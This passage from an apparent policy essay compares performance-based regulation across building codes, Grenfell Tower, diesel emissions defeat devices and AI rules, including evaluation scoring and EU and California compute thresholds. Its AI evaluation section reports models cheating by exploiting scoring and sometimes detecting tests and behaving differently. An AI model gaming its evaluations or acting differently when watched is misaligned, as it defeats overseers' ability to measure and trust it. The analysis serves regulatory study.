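Mark Kirby, writing in The Conversation, blames the switch to a code that set only outcomes. He argues that without strict guidance on procedure, builders came to value speed and profit above quality. He and his colleagues surveyed 106 people in the industry, who described a culture that puts time and cost first. Their answers are informative about the industry today but are weak evidence about what rotted houses in the 1990s. The Hunn report's findings support Kirby's view better. An inspector with a list of permitted walls would at least have noticed that the new ones were not on it.

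A former architect who writes for Building Today takes the opposite view and claims that not one leaky building complied with the code. This is true almost by definition, because the code required walls to keep out water. It is a good defence of the code's goal, but not of a system that let officials approve tens of thousands of buildings that failed to meet it. The columnist also says that the original acceptable solution for cladding covered three types of wall only nominally and had nothing useful on windows, because its drafters expected architects to work out the rest from the code's goals. That left councils and certifiers to judge the new walls largely for themselves.

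May notes that new claddings also failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. This is the strongest evidence that the form of the code did not cause the leaks. The use of untreated timber is further evidence. Builders could use it because of a 1995 change to New Zealand's technical standard for timber treatment, and a committee could have made the same change under the old system. The Hunn report and a parliamentary inquiry both criticised how the system worked but wanted to keep performance-based rules.

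May thinks New Zealand's old rules would have let the problem arise but would probably have exposed it before it became a crisis. Vancouver, for example, suspended use of the cladding until Canada updated its code. But leaks in British Columbia's apartment blocks had already done enough damage by 1998 for the province to set up a commission of inquiry. A prescriptive code gives regulators a clear way to ban a failing method, but they must first notice the failure.

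May saw accountability as the central problem. Builders who are responsible for results, rather than for following instructions, are accountable only if someone can observe or predict those results. New Zealand let builders choose their methods without paying for the expertise needed to check them. Local authorities and certifiers could not judge the new claddings, and many councils were reluctant to be strict because they wanted development. A developer could build where the council was lenient or hire a private certifier instead. May describes a race to the bottom in approvals, which is also the danger in letting AI developers choose their own private regulators.

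The designers of the system expected lawsuits to make up for light regulation. Easton gives the example of cladding that falls off after 14 years, where the builder, architect, supplier, developer and council may all share the blame. The owner may be unable to sue any of them, because the Act barred claims after ten years, as Mosley explains, even though the code required cladding to last 15. Owners who sued in time often found that the builder's company no longer existed. Any party at fault could be liable for the whole loss, so the councils, which could raise money from local taxes, ended up paying the others' shares.

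New Zealand's Building Performance Guarantee Corporation, a public body, protected buyers of new homes until the government closed it in 1987. The commission that designed the new building law recommended something similar, but the government left it out. Easton suggests that such a body might have identified the problem earlier. An insurer paying claims from across the country can notice a pattern that a council dealing with a few rotten houses would miss.

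The performance-based code probably did not cause the leaks, but it made good checking far more important at a time when the checking was getting worse. If everyone in New Zealand had fully obeyed the code, the houses would have stayed dry, so the checking failed rather than the standard. American employers, by contrast, can obey the workplace exposure limits of 1971 and still make their workers ill, so there the standard itself has failed. Replacing the standard is the obvious remedy in the American case, but it would not have improved inspection in New Zealand.

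New Zealand's 2004 Building Act required councils to gain accreditation before they could approve buildings, and seven years later no private body had been accredited. The government also made the rules more prescriptive. The Building Today columnist complains that councils now prefer the published methods to anything original, so the code works much like a prescriptive one in practice. By contrast, a more recent plan, described in AUT's *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem*, would let approved companies skip some outside checks, subject to government audits. Another recent proposal would make those who do defective work more responsible for it.

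### Grenfell Tower

New Zealand's builders had little guidance on how to meet the code, while the extensive fire guidance for English builders was dangerously unclear.

Since 1985, English building regulations have mostly stated the results a building must achieve. One requires that a building's external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of its height, use and position. The government publishes separate guidance, Approved Document B, on how to meet the fire requirements. Builders may use another method, and following the guidance does not guarantee that a building complies.

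Between 2012 and 2016, contractors refurbished Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and covered it with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, which burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017 a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the cladding and up the building, and 72 people died. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls had not met the legal requirement to adequately resist the spread of fire, because they had helped it to spread.

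The Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, explains how the building came to have such a wall. Approved Document B accepted outer surfaces rated Class 0, a rating based on small-scale tests of how a product's surface behaved in a fire. Panels with a polyethylene core could achieve this rating because their surface was aluminium. In 2001, panels of this type burned violently in a large-scale test funded by the government. The government did not publish the result or remove Class 0 from the guidance. The Inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products performed in tests.

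Each of the people who should have caught the mistake assumed that somebody else had. The Inquiry criticised the architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor for failing to make sure the wall was safe, and the local council's building control department for failing to scrutinise it. According to Layton, a 2009 review in New Zealand had found similar confusion, with designers thinking that meeting the code was the builder's job and builders thinking it was the council's.

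The English requirement lasted well in one sense. It was about thirty years old when contractors put up the panels, had never needed amending, and plainly prohibited a wall that spread fire up a tower. If everyone had met it, the cladding would never have gone up. But the guidance people used to judge whether they had met it was wrong, because a panel could have a Class 0 rating and still be deadly. Many in the industry treated this guidance as if it were the law, and the Inquiry recommended that it carry a clear warning against doing so.

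A vague goal makes reliance on certificates more likely. The word "adequately" leaves contractors to decide how much fire spread is too much, and using the rating on a certificate is far easier. Officials struggle with the same question. May cites a survey of people who help write American building codes, in which only 20 percent were comfortable putting a number on acceptable deaths as part of a risk analysis.

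In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats more than 18 metres high, so inspectors no longer have to predict how such a wall would burn.

### Tall timber buildings

A list of permitted methods can also exclude good ones. Cross-laminated timber consists of layers of boards glued at right angles to form thick, strong panels. European firms developed it in the 1990s, and it can replace concrete or steel in fairly tall buildings. It burns slowly and at a fairly predictable rate because the charred outside insulates the wood beneath.

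The International Building Code, the model for building law in most American states, limited heavy timber buildings to 85 feet, or about six storeys. The limit applied regardless of how well a particular design would survive a fire. A developer who wanted to build higher had to persuade local officials under an equivalence clause, and few tried. Under England's performance-based rules, a nine-storey block of flats at Murray Grove in London, with eight storeys of cross-laminated timber, was finished by 2009. The American model code did not allow timber buildings of that height without special approval until its 2021 edition, which permits up to 18 storeys and 270 feet if fire-resistant material covers all the timber.

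Americans learned more about how timber buildings burn during the twelve-year gap, so the delay was not purely a disadvantage of prescription. Fire tests showed that some glues soften in the heat, so that charred layers fall away and expose fresh wood to the flames. In 2018 the North American manufacturing standard began to require glues that pass a test for this. In 2017 researchers burned furnished, full-size timber apartments at a federal laboratory in Maryland, and the committee drafting the new rules used the results. The first tall timber buildings in Europe may be perfectly safe, but they went up before anyone had much of this evidence, so the officials who approved them knew less than American officials do now.

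The new American rules still name a material and set heights for it, so a different kind of timber panel could face another long wait. The 2024 edition relaxed the rules after more fire tests, allowing builders to leave much more of the timber uncovered in buildings of up to 12 storeys. England has tightened its rules instead. Its 2018 ban also applies to structural timber in the external walls of tall blocks of flats, so a developer could not build Murray Grove the same way today.

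### How long a defect stays hidden

A rule that walls must keep out water will apply to any new type of wall, but inspectors know which walls do so from those that already exist, so the rule can outlast the means of verifying it. Zuccollo and Hensen argue that performance-based regulation fails when testing cannot keep up with innovation, either because there are too many new methods or because their faults take too long to appear.

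The damage depends heavily on that delay. If builders put up *N* homes a year with a new method, and its defects take *D* years to show, they will have built about *N* × *D* defective homes before anyone knows to stop. At 5,000 homes a year and a delay of eight years, that is 40,000 homes. A regulator can reduce *D* by finding a faster test, or *N* by limiting early use of the method.

Tall timber buildings suited the first approach. Fire does its damage in hours, so researchers could burn a full-size apartment in an afternoon and learn a good deal about how a real fire would behave. Rot takes years, and although a laboratory could have sprayed the New Zealand walls with water, the test would have been useful only if someone had thought to combine wind-driven rain, imperfect joints, untreated timber and no gap.

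Limiting early use does not require that kind of foresight. Zuccollo and Hensen discuss a proposal by Peter Mumford, who has studied the crisis at length, to treat new rules as experiments. The regulator might allow a thousand houses of a new design, inspect them regularly, and decide later whether to allow more. Zuccollo and Hensen doubt this would work for housing, because the wait would be long and several innovations would be on trial at once, often in the same house. They are probably right that it would slow innovation a lot. But if New Zealand had limited the new walls this way in 1993, it would have had a thousand rotten houses of each design instead of tens of thousands.

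## Whether performance tests keep measuring what they were written to measure

Unlike New Zealand's building inspectors, who had no good test for an unfamiliar wall, regulators of vehicle exhaust have had a precise test for decades. Even so, manufacturers have repeatedly built engines that passed it and then polluted far more on the road. To certify a car, a technician drives it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The law limits how much of each pollutant the car may emit during that drive.

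Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014) explain in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* that regulators can compare vehicles' emissions directly only if all the vehicles are tested under the same narrow conditions. But a laboratory has no hills, traffic or bad weather, and the test's sequence of speeds leaves out hard acceleration. The drafters had to assume that an engine that ran cleanly during the test would run about as cleanly elsewhere. That assumption was fairly safe until electronic control gave engines many more ways to behave differently on the road than in the laboratory.

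### Truck engines in the 1990s

American regulators tested truck engines on a bench, outside the truck. According to DieselNet's *Heavy-Duty FTP Transient Cycle*, the test imitated truck and bus driving in and around American cities. It was also meant to be harder to exploit than earlier tests. The EPA had pushed for this more varied test after seeing carmakers tune their emission controls to pass simple ones, according to agency documents quoted in *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004).

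By the early 1990s, computers controlled when many diesel engines injected their fuel. Injecting it slightly earlier saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. A computer could inject late during the stop-and-go driving of the emissions test, then inject earlier once the truck had been cruising for a while. The EPA estimated that this improved fuel economy by 4 to 8 percent. A truck that burns 15,000 gallons a year would save roughly 600 to 1,100 gallons, so buyers had good reason to prefer such an engine.

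In October 1998, seven manufacturers settled with the government over 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the normal level of nitrogen oxides on the highway, according to EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*. The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend more than $1 billion in all. In *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution from 2004 and Later Model Year* (2000), EPA estimated that the engines had released 1.3 million excess tons of nitrogen oxides in 1998 alone, about 5 percent of the American total that year. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

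Whether the companies broke the law is less clear. DieselNet's *US diesel engine makers reach $1 billion deal with the EPA* (1998) reports that they denied wrongdoing. They argued that the numerical limits applied only under the conditions the test represented. The EPA replied that the software was a "defeat device", an illegal means of switching off emission controls outside the test. The two sides settled, so no court had to decide whether the companies had broken the law.

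It is hard to define what counts as a defeat device, because an engine sometimes has to change its settings to prevent damage. When the EPA faced the same question about cars in 1972, a staff memo observed that even a carburettor could strictly count as one. Another staff paper recommended revising the test rather than rejecting vehicles for their emissions outside it.

Morriss and colleagues also argue that the EPA had known about the software for years. Caterpillar helped fund their work, but their evidence deserves attention. In 1991, Mercedes-Benz showed agency officials that a competitor's engine changed its timing once it had run longer than the test. An EPA employee who reviewed the data wrote that manufacturers were tailoring engines to the test. Agency officials maintained that they discovered the problem only in 1997.

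Whichever account is right, nobody had to petition the agency, as carmakers did when their headlamps were forbidden. An engine maker that finds a cheaper way to pass a test has a strong incentive not to disclose it. Products can therefore keep getting excellent results on a performance-based standard's tests long after the standard has stopped controlling the hazard.

The settlement added several tests to the old one. One measured emissions at 13 combinations of steady speed and load, which better represented highway driving. Another capped emissions at about 1.25 times the limit across a wide range of conditions. Manufacturers also had to test engines in use. Most manufacturers had to meet the new requirements by October 2002. The EPA wrote similar tests into a general rule in 2000, but a law guaranteeing manufacturers four years' notice delayed those tests until the 2007 model year, 16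 years after the Mercedes-Benz presentation.

General Motors objected that a fully loaded truck climbing a hill into the wind on a hot day had to meet the same cap as an almost empty one going downhill. The objection had some merit, because a limit that an engine must meet in nearly all operating conditions is stricter than the same limit averaged over a short drive. A regulator that changes only the test is therefore still amending the standard.

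### Volkswagen and the European diesels

Volkswagen's case was much less ambiguous. From the 2009 to the 2016 model years, it sold about 590,000 diesel cars and SUVs in the United States with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. The government's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the clues the software used to detect a test. Steering wheel position was useful because there is little reason to turn the wheel when a car is tested on rollers.

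On the road, the smaller of the two engine types emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and the larger up to nine times, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of civil settlements.

The discovery owed a good deal to luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, so it paid researchers at West Virginia University to test cars on American roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The leader of the research team had belonged to a group that pioneered portable emissions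 testing as part of the 1998 truck settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*. The truck settlement thus helped expose the Volkswagen scandal, but only because a private group paid for the tests.

A gap between laboratory and road emissions was common in Europe too, and much of it may have been legal. Before the scandal, Franco and colleagues analysed road tests of 15 diesel cars from six manufacturers, including the American tests. On average the cars emitted 7.1 times the nitrogen oxides allowed by Euro 6, then the newest European standard. Most of the highest peaks occurred during ordinary driving, such as climbing a hill or pulling away from a stop. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2018) reported on more than 700,000 roadside measurements, which showed almost no fall in real nitrogen oxide emissions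 from diesel cars built between 1996 and 2015, even though laboratory limits became much stricter over that period.

The cleanest of the 15 cars roughly met the limit on the road and the dirtiest exceeded it by a factor of 25. Both used selective catalytic reduction, a system that breaks down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, so both would have satisfied a rule requiring that system. The difference came partly from how the manufacturers had set up their engines and controls, which a list of required parts would not have covered. The diesel cases are therefore strong evidence against trusting a laboratory test, but much weaker evidence for prescribing equipment.

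### Why freedom of method invites this

Cary Coglianese argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a performance-based standard can be only as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. A regulator can enforce only what it measures, so firms that are free to choose their method look for the cheapest way to pass the test, which may not achieve the result the standard was meant to produce.

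Suppose it costs a manufacturer $500 per car to keep emissions low at all times and $200 to keep them low only during the test. On a million cars, the second option saves $300 million. A manufacturer that cares only about money will choose it unless the expected cost of being caught exceeds that saving. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the penalties and lost sales would have to exceed $6 billion. Honest firms face pressure as well, because a competitor that games the test can sell a cheaper or more powerful car.

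In *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash (2017) go further and say that performance-based regulation may even invite firms to innovate in ways that defeat its purpose. Firms can also evade prescriptive rules. For example, a power plant might install a required scrubber and leave it switched off. Coglianese accepts this but claims that a narrow, measurable target makes some kinds of failure more likely. That is plausible, but the diesel cases can't prove it because there was no matching set of engines under prescriptive rules.

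A performance test can produce bad results even when manufacturers don't try to evade it. Coglianese gives two examples in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers supplied containers that many adults could not open either. Frustrated adults left the tops off, which made poisoning more likely. The original air bag test used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it created additional danger for children and smaller adults. In both cases regulators eventually fixed the problem by adding what the test had left out, and manufacturers then designed for it.

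### Testing on the road

Investigations by the German, Dutch, French and British authorities pointed to a failure in how Europe checked compliance, according to ICCT (2016). Europe responded by testing cars on ordinary roads, with portable instruments that draw exhaust directly from the tailpipe as the car is driven. The new regulation came into force in September 2017 (*On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles*, 2020).

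European trucks had already provided some evidence that testing vehicles in use could work. ICCT (2017) found that Euro VI trucks, unlike Euro 6 cars, did not systematically emit much more nitrogen oxides in everyday use than in certification tests. Regulators had been using portable instruments to check trucks in service. Trucks and cars differ in other ways that may explain some of the result, but the comparison covers the same pollutant, continent and years.

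Early results for cars were good. The German motoring club ADAC drove six diesels approved under the new rules in temperatures from about freezing to 8°C, at which exhaust treatment tends to work less well. DieselNet reports that they emitted between 1 and 56 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against a laboratory limit of 80. DieselNet suggests that road testing, together with other recent changes, may have solved a problem that had lasted almost two decades. Six cars are a small sample, but all of them were below the limit, whereas the earlier average was seven times the limit.

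The road test also had gaps. Regulators at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe cites a Ford Focus that emitted 119 milligrams and another diesel that exceeded 100 on all three test drives. Both complied only because of the allowance. The test also covers a limited range of conditions. Concawe (2020), a study from the oil industry's research body, found that approved test drives cover a large proportion of normal European driving, but that very high speeds, heavy congestion or severe cold might still make it hard for a compliant car to control its emissions.

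Road testing makes evasion harder because the test closely resembles normal use. Software can detect that a car is on rollers because it never turns a corner, but it has far fewer clues when the test is an ordinary drive. The simplest way to pass is then to build a car that is clean in ordinary driving. Diesel emissions are also easier to observe than most hazards, because the instrument measures the pollutant itself and every diesel car emits some of it on every trip.

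### Tests of AI models

AI developers use tests, usually called evaluations, to judge how capable a model is and sometimes whether it has reached a capability threshold. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a named test. This promise applies however the model is built, but it may be less precise than it looks. Results from 2026 show that such a score can depend heavily on choices the developer would probably not specify in the promise.

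METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting these attempts as failures gives a lower figure than counting them as successes.

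If a developer had promised to strengthen its security once a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, the two higher figures would require it to act and the lowest would not. There are reasonable arguments for either reading. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, but one that finds unexpected ways around a scoring system may be dangerous for that reason. Unless the promise includes a rule for scoring cheating, the developer can choose whether the promise applies.

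Part of the spread also comes from the shortage of very long tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and estimates the model's horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If the model usually succeeds on the longest tasks available, its estimated horizon is longer than any task in the data. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. A model that completes 80 percent of the 16-hour tasks has odds of 4 to 1, so its estimated horizon is 64 hours. At 95 percent, the odds are 19 to 1 and the estimate rises to 304 hours. A handful of disputed attempts could move a model from one figure to the other. METR said its June figures were not robust.

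ARC Prize Foundation found a different sort of ambiguity in September 2026, when a model's score on its ARC-AGI-3 test depended on the software around the model. The test puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without special training. A model needs software, called a harness, to show it what is happening and carry out its moves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

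Neither score is wrong. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize treats its result as the like-for-like figure. But a safety commitment is meant to anticipate what people could do with the model. Customers and attackers can write their own software around a model, so the higher score is probably the better guide for that purpose. If a company had promised to act at 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying a harness, one score would have triggered the promise and the other, on the same day, would not. The EPA had a similar problem when it tested engines outside their trucks.

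A more basic problem is that the questions may be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had widely used to compare models. The company examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a model that solved every task correctly might score only about 84 percent. OpenAI's audit of a second coding benchmark also found faulty tasks.

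These faults matter more as models improve. When the best models solved 30 percent of the tasks, 82 faulty tasks hardly affected the ranking. Near the top of the scale, they could account for most of the remaining failures. A commitment to act when a model scores 90 percent might then never take effect, however capable the models became. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Without knowing the size of both errors, nobody could tell whether a score of 85 percent understated or overstated a model's ability.

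### What a new test can repair

A test runs out of range when the technology improves beyond what it can measure. METR's tasks are too short for the strongest models, and a coding benchmark stops being informative once most of the remaining failures come from bad questions. This failure is the easiest to repair, by writing harder tasks or correcting the bad questions, but the repair may not last. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months, tasks eight times as long would last one year. To calibrate them, METR would have to find skilled people willing to spend more than a hundred hours on each.

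Results from a new test also can't be compared directly with old ones, which was the difficulty with ARI's rule against lowering the margin of safety. To set an equivalent threshold on the new test, the developer would need to run both tests on the same models for a while before retiring the old one.

Even if a test keeps its range, its conditions can stop matching how people use the product. The truck test imitated city driving when much of the pollution came from highways, and the air bag test left out children. Regulators can fix this if they know how people use the product, and with cars they can observe that directly. With AI models, the conditions keep changing after the test because users find new uses for a released model and build new software around it. A developer would have to repeat its tests on released models with the best software then available, but a commitment to only one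 test before release doesn't require this.

A performance test is hardest to repair when the tested party adapts to it. The EPA wrote its truck test in response to carmakers who had learned to pass simpler ones, and engine makers then learned to pass the new test. They could have adapted to another fixed, published test in the same way. AI developers can likewise train a model, deliberately or by accident, on material close to a well-known benchmark, which raises its score more than its ability. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

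An independent tester can make it harder for developers to adapt to a test by choosing tasks they have not seen, changing the tasks without notice, and examining the model's training as well as its answers. The law can also prohibit evasion directly, as American law did with defeat devices. That ban gave the government a case against Volkswagen once it had evidence, but for nearly seven years the ban did not help it find any.

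Carmakers in Europe adapted to the road test largely by building cleaner cars, because the test measured the harm itself under conditions close to normal use. A regulator could measure common AI harms in much the same way. For example, it could check a random sample of a model's real medical advice, and a developer would have trouble improving the results without improving the advice. For rare dangers such as nerve agents, testers have only a proxy, so a good score may mean that the model is safe or that the developer has learned what the testers look for.

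Drafters of an AI commitment can settle some of this in advance by specifying which harness to use, how to score cheating and what happens if the test turns out to be faulty. That would resolve the disputes over METR's and ARC Prize's figures. Anthropic has acknowledged the same ambiguity in its own thresholds. But each detail ties the commitment more closely to current models. Even the best harness available today will soon be outdated, so someone needs the authority to replace it, and this should not be the developer whose model is about to fail.

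## AI rules tied to a technique, a quantity of computing or a release

AI rules can also go out of date because of the technical terms that decide when they apply. A law may cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A company may promise a safeguard that depends on how today's models work, or one that starts only when it releases a model. In each case the drafters made an assumption about AI that was roughly true at the time, and some of those assumptions held for less than two years.

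### What a compute threshold assumes

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. These providers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model from cyberattack, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

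Article 51 of the Act defines which models these are. The version in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to July 2026, covers any model with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 has no separate capability test, so its main duties don't cover a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

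For several years, the most reliable way to get a better model was to pre-train a larger one on more text. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that prediction errors fell in a regular pattern as computing increased, so people could roughly forecast what a training run would produce. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A developer can estimate how much computing a run will use before it starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's early policy also relied on the link between computing and ability when it used growth in computing to decide how often to retest a model.

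Nobody had found a particular amount of computing at which models become dangerous. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Most of its supporters treated the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes 10<sup>25</sup> as an initial figure for capturing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

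### A worked count

Anyone can estimate a model's training computation if the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. For each token, every parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. The total is therefore roughly

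*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed both numbers for its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek pre-trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use do any arithmetic, so the estimate is

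6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

or 94 percent of the European threshold. A model of the same total size that used every parameter for every token would have needed about 33 times as much, which would put it well over California's line too.

Whether V4-Pro is above the European line depends on its exact token count and on how much computing the developer used in post-training, the later stage in which it teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. "More than 32 trillion" tokens might mean 34.1 trillion, which would be enough to cross the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of total training computing for newer models that reason before answering. The table applies a range of shares to V4-Pro.

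| Post-training as a share of all training | Estimated total (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 5% | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| 10% | 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| 20% | 1.18 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

The formula is also only approximate, so an outsider can't tell from these figures whether the model exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek presumably can, but it would still have to decide what counts as training. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several harder questions. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? Does an experimental technique count if the model learned nothing from it? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training?

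A legislature could answer each of these questions, but it would have to keep answering new ones, and two American states might answer differently. A company close to the threshold would have an incentive to choose the answers that keep it below. In November 2026, an open letter asked EU leaders to build the EU's own capacity to check providers' claims about their computing (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

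### More capability from less training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI used this method to build o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Until then, developers had typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computing.

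That estimate is rough and varies by task, but a saving of that size can take a model below a fixed threshold. Suppose a model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train under the old approach, five times the European threshold. If the developer cuts pre-training compute to a tenth and leaves post-training unchanged, an equally capable model takes about 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly half the threshold.

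A regulator who ranked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training computation would probably have put the weaker model first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Each earlier generation had been about 100 times larger than the last. Had GPT-5 continued that trend, its pre-training alone would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

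Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on experiments was growing fast, so GPT-5 may well have taken more computing to develop overall. Epoch AI also thought the reversal would be temporary, because post-training was growing too quickly to keep using little computing, and expected GPT-6 to use more computing than GPT-4.5. The link between computing and capability may therefore recover, but it had been weak for some time before GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training computation, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would compound to more than fiftyfold over that period.

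Both thresholds also leave out the computing that a model uses after training. A reasoning model usually does better on hard problems if it has longer to work on them, so a user with a large budget can use a modest model to get results that would otherwise require a bigger one. Counting this computing would not help much, because a popular model that answers millions of easy questions would soon pass any threshold.

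A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one by using the larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The small model can pick up much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal with part of this problem by including the computing used to train the original model in the distilled model's count (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This works when a company distills its own model, but it is much harder to apply when a rival collects a model's answers through its public service. The rival probably doesn't know how much computing went into the original, and the original developer may not know that anyone copied it.

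The European threshold now covers some less capable models and can miss more capable ones. Austria's regulator estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is four times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out two years later and is almost certainly more capable. The law presumes that Llama 3 405B poses a systemic risk but leaves DeepSeek-V4-Pro's status uncertain. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Many of these will be no more dangerous than models that people have already used for years, but the Commission's staff will have to deal with all of them.

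### Whether to keep the threshold

Someone who accepts all of this could still defend a compute threshold as a first filter. Officials can use the count to choose which models to examine, then use better evidence to decide. The EU law is written to work this way. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

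This makes the errors less serious, provided that somebody notices the models below the cutoff. Caputo argues that the cutoff will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the other criteria are vague and the Commission can't evaluate every general-purpose model. He thinks officials have implicitly relied on knowing which few companies to watch. If smaller firms learn to build very capable models cheaply, that knowledge will be less useful. California has no second step, so everything there depends on the cutoff.

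The Commission can also amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. So far it has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The text still had the original figure at the end of July, days before the Commission gained the power to enforce it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

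Even a prompt amendment could correct only one kind of error, because Llama 3 405B used more computing than the more capable V4-Pro, and no single threshold can separate them correctly. Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would release Llama 3 405B from the Commission's presumption but put V4-Pro clearly outside it as well. Lowering it to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> would include V4-Pro along with many weaker models.

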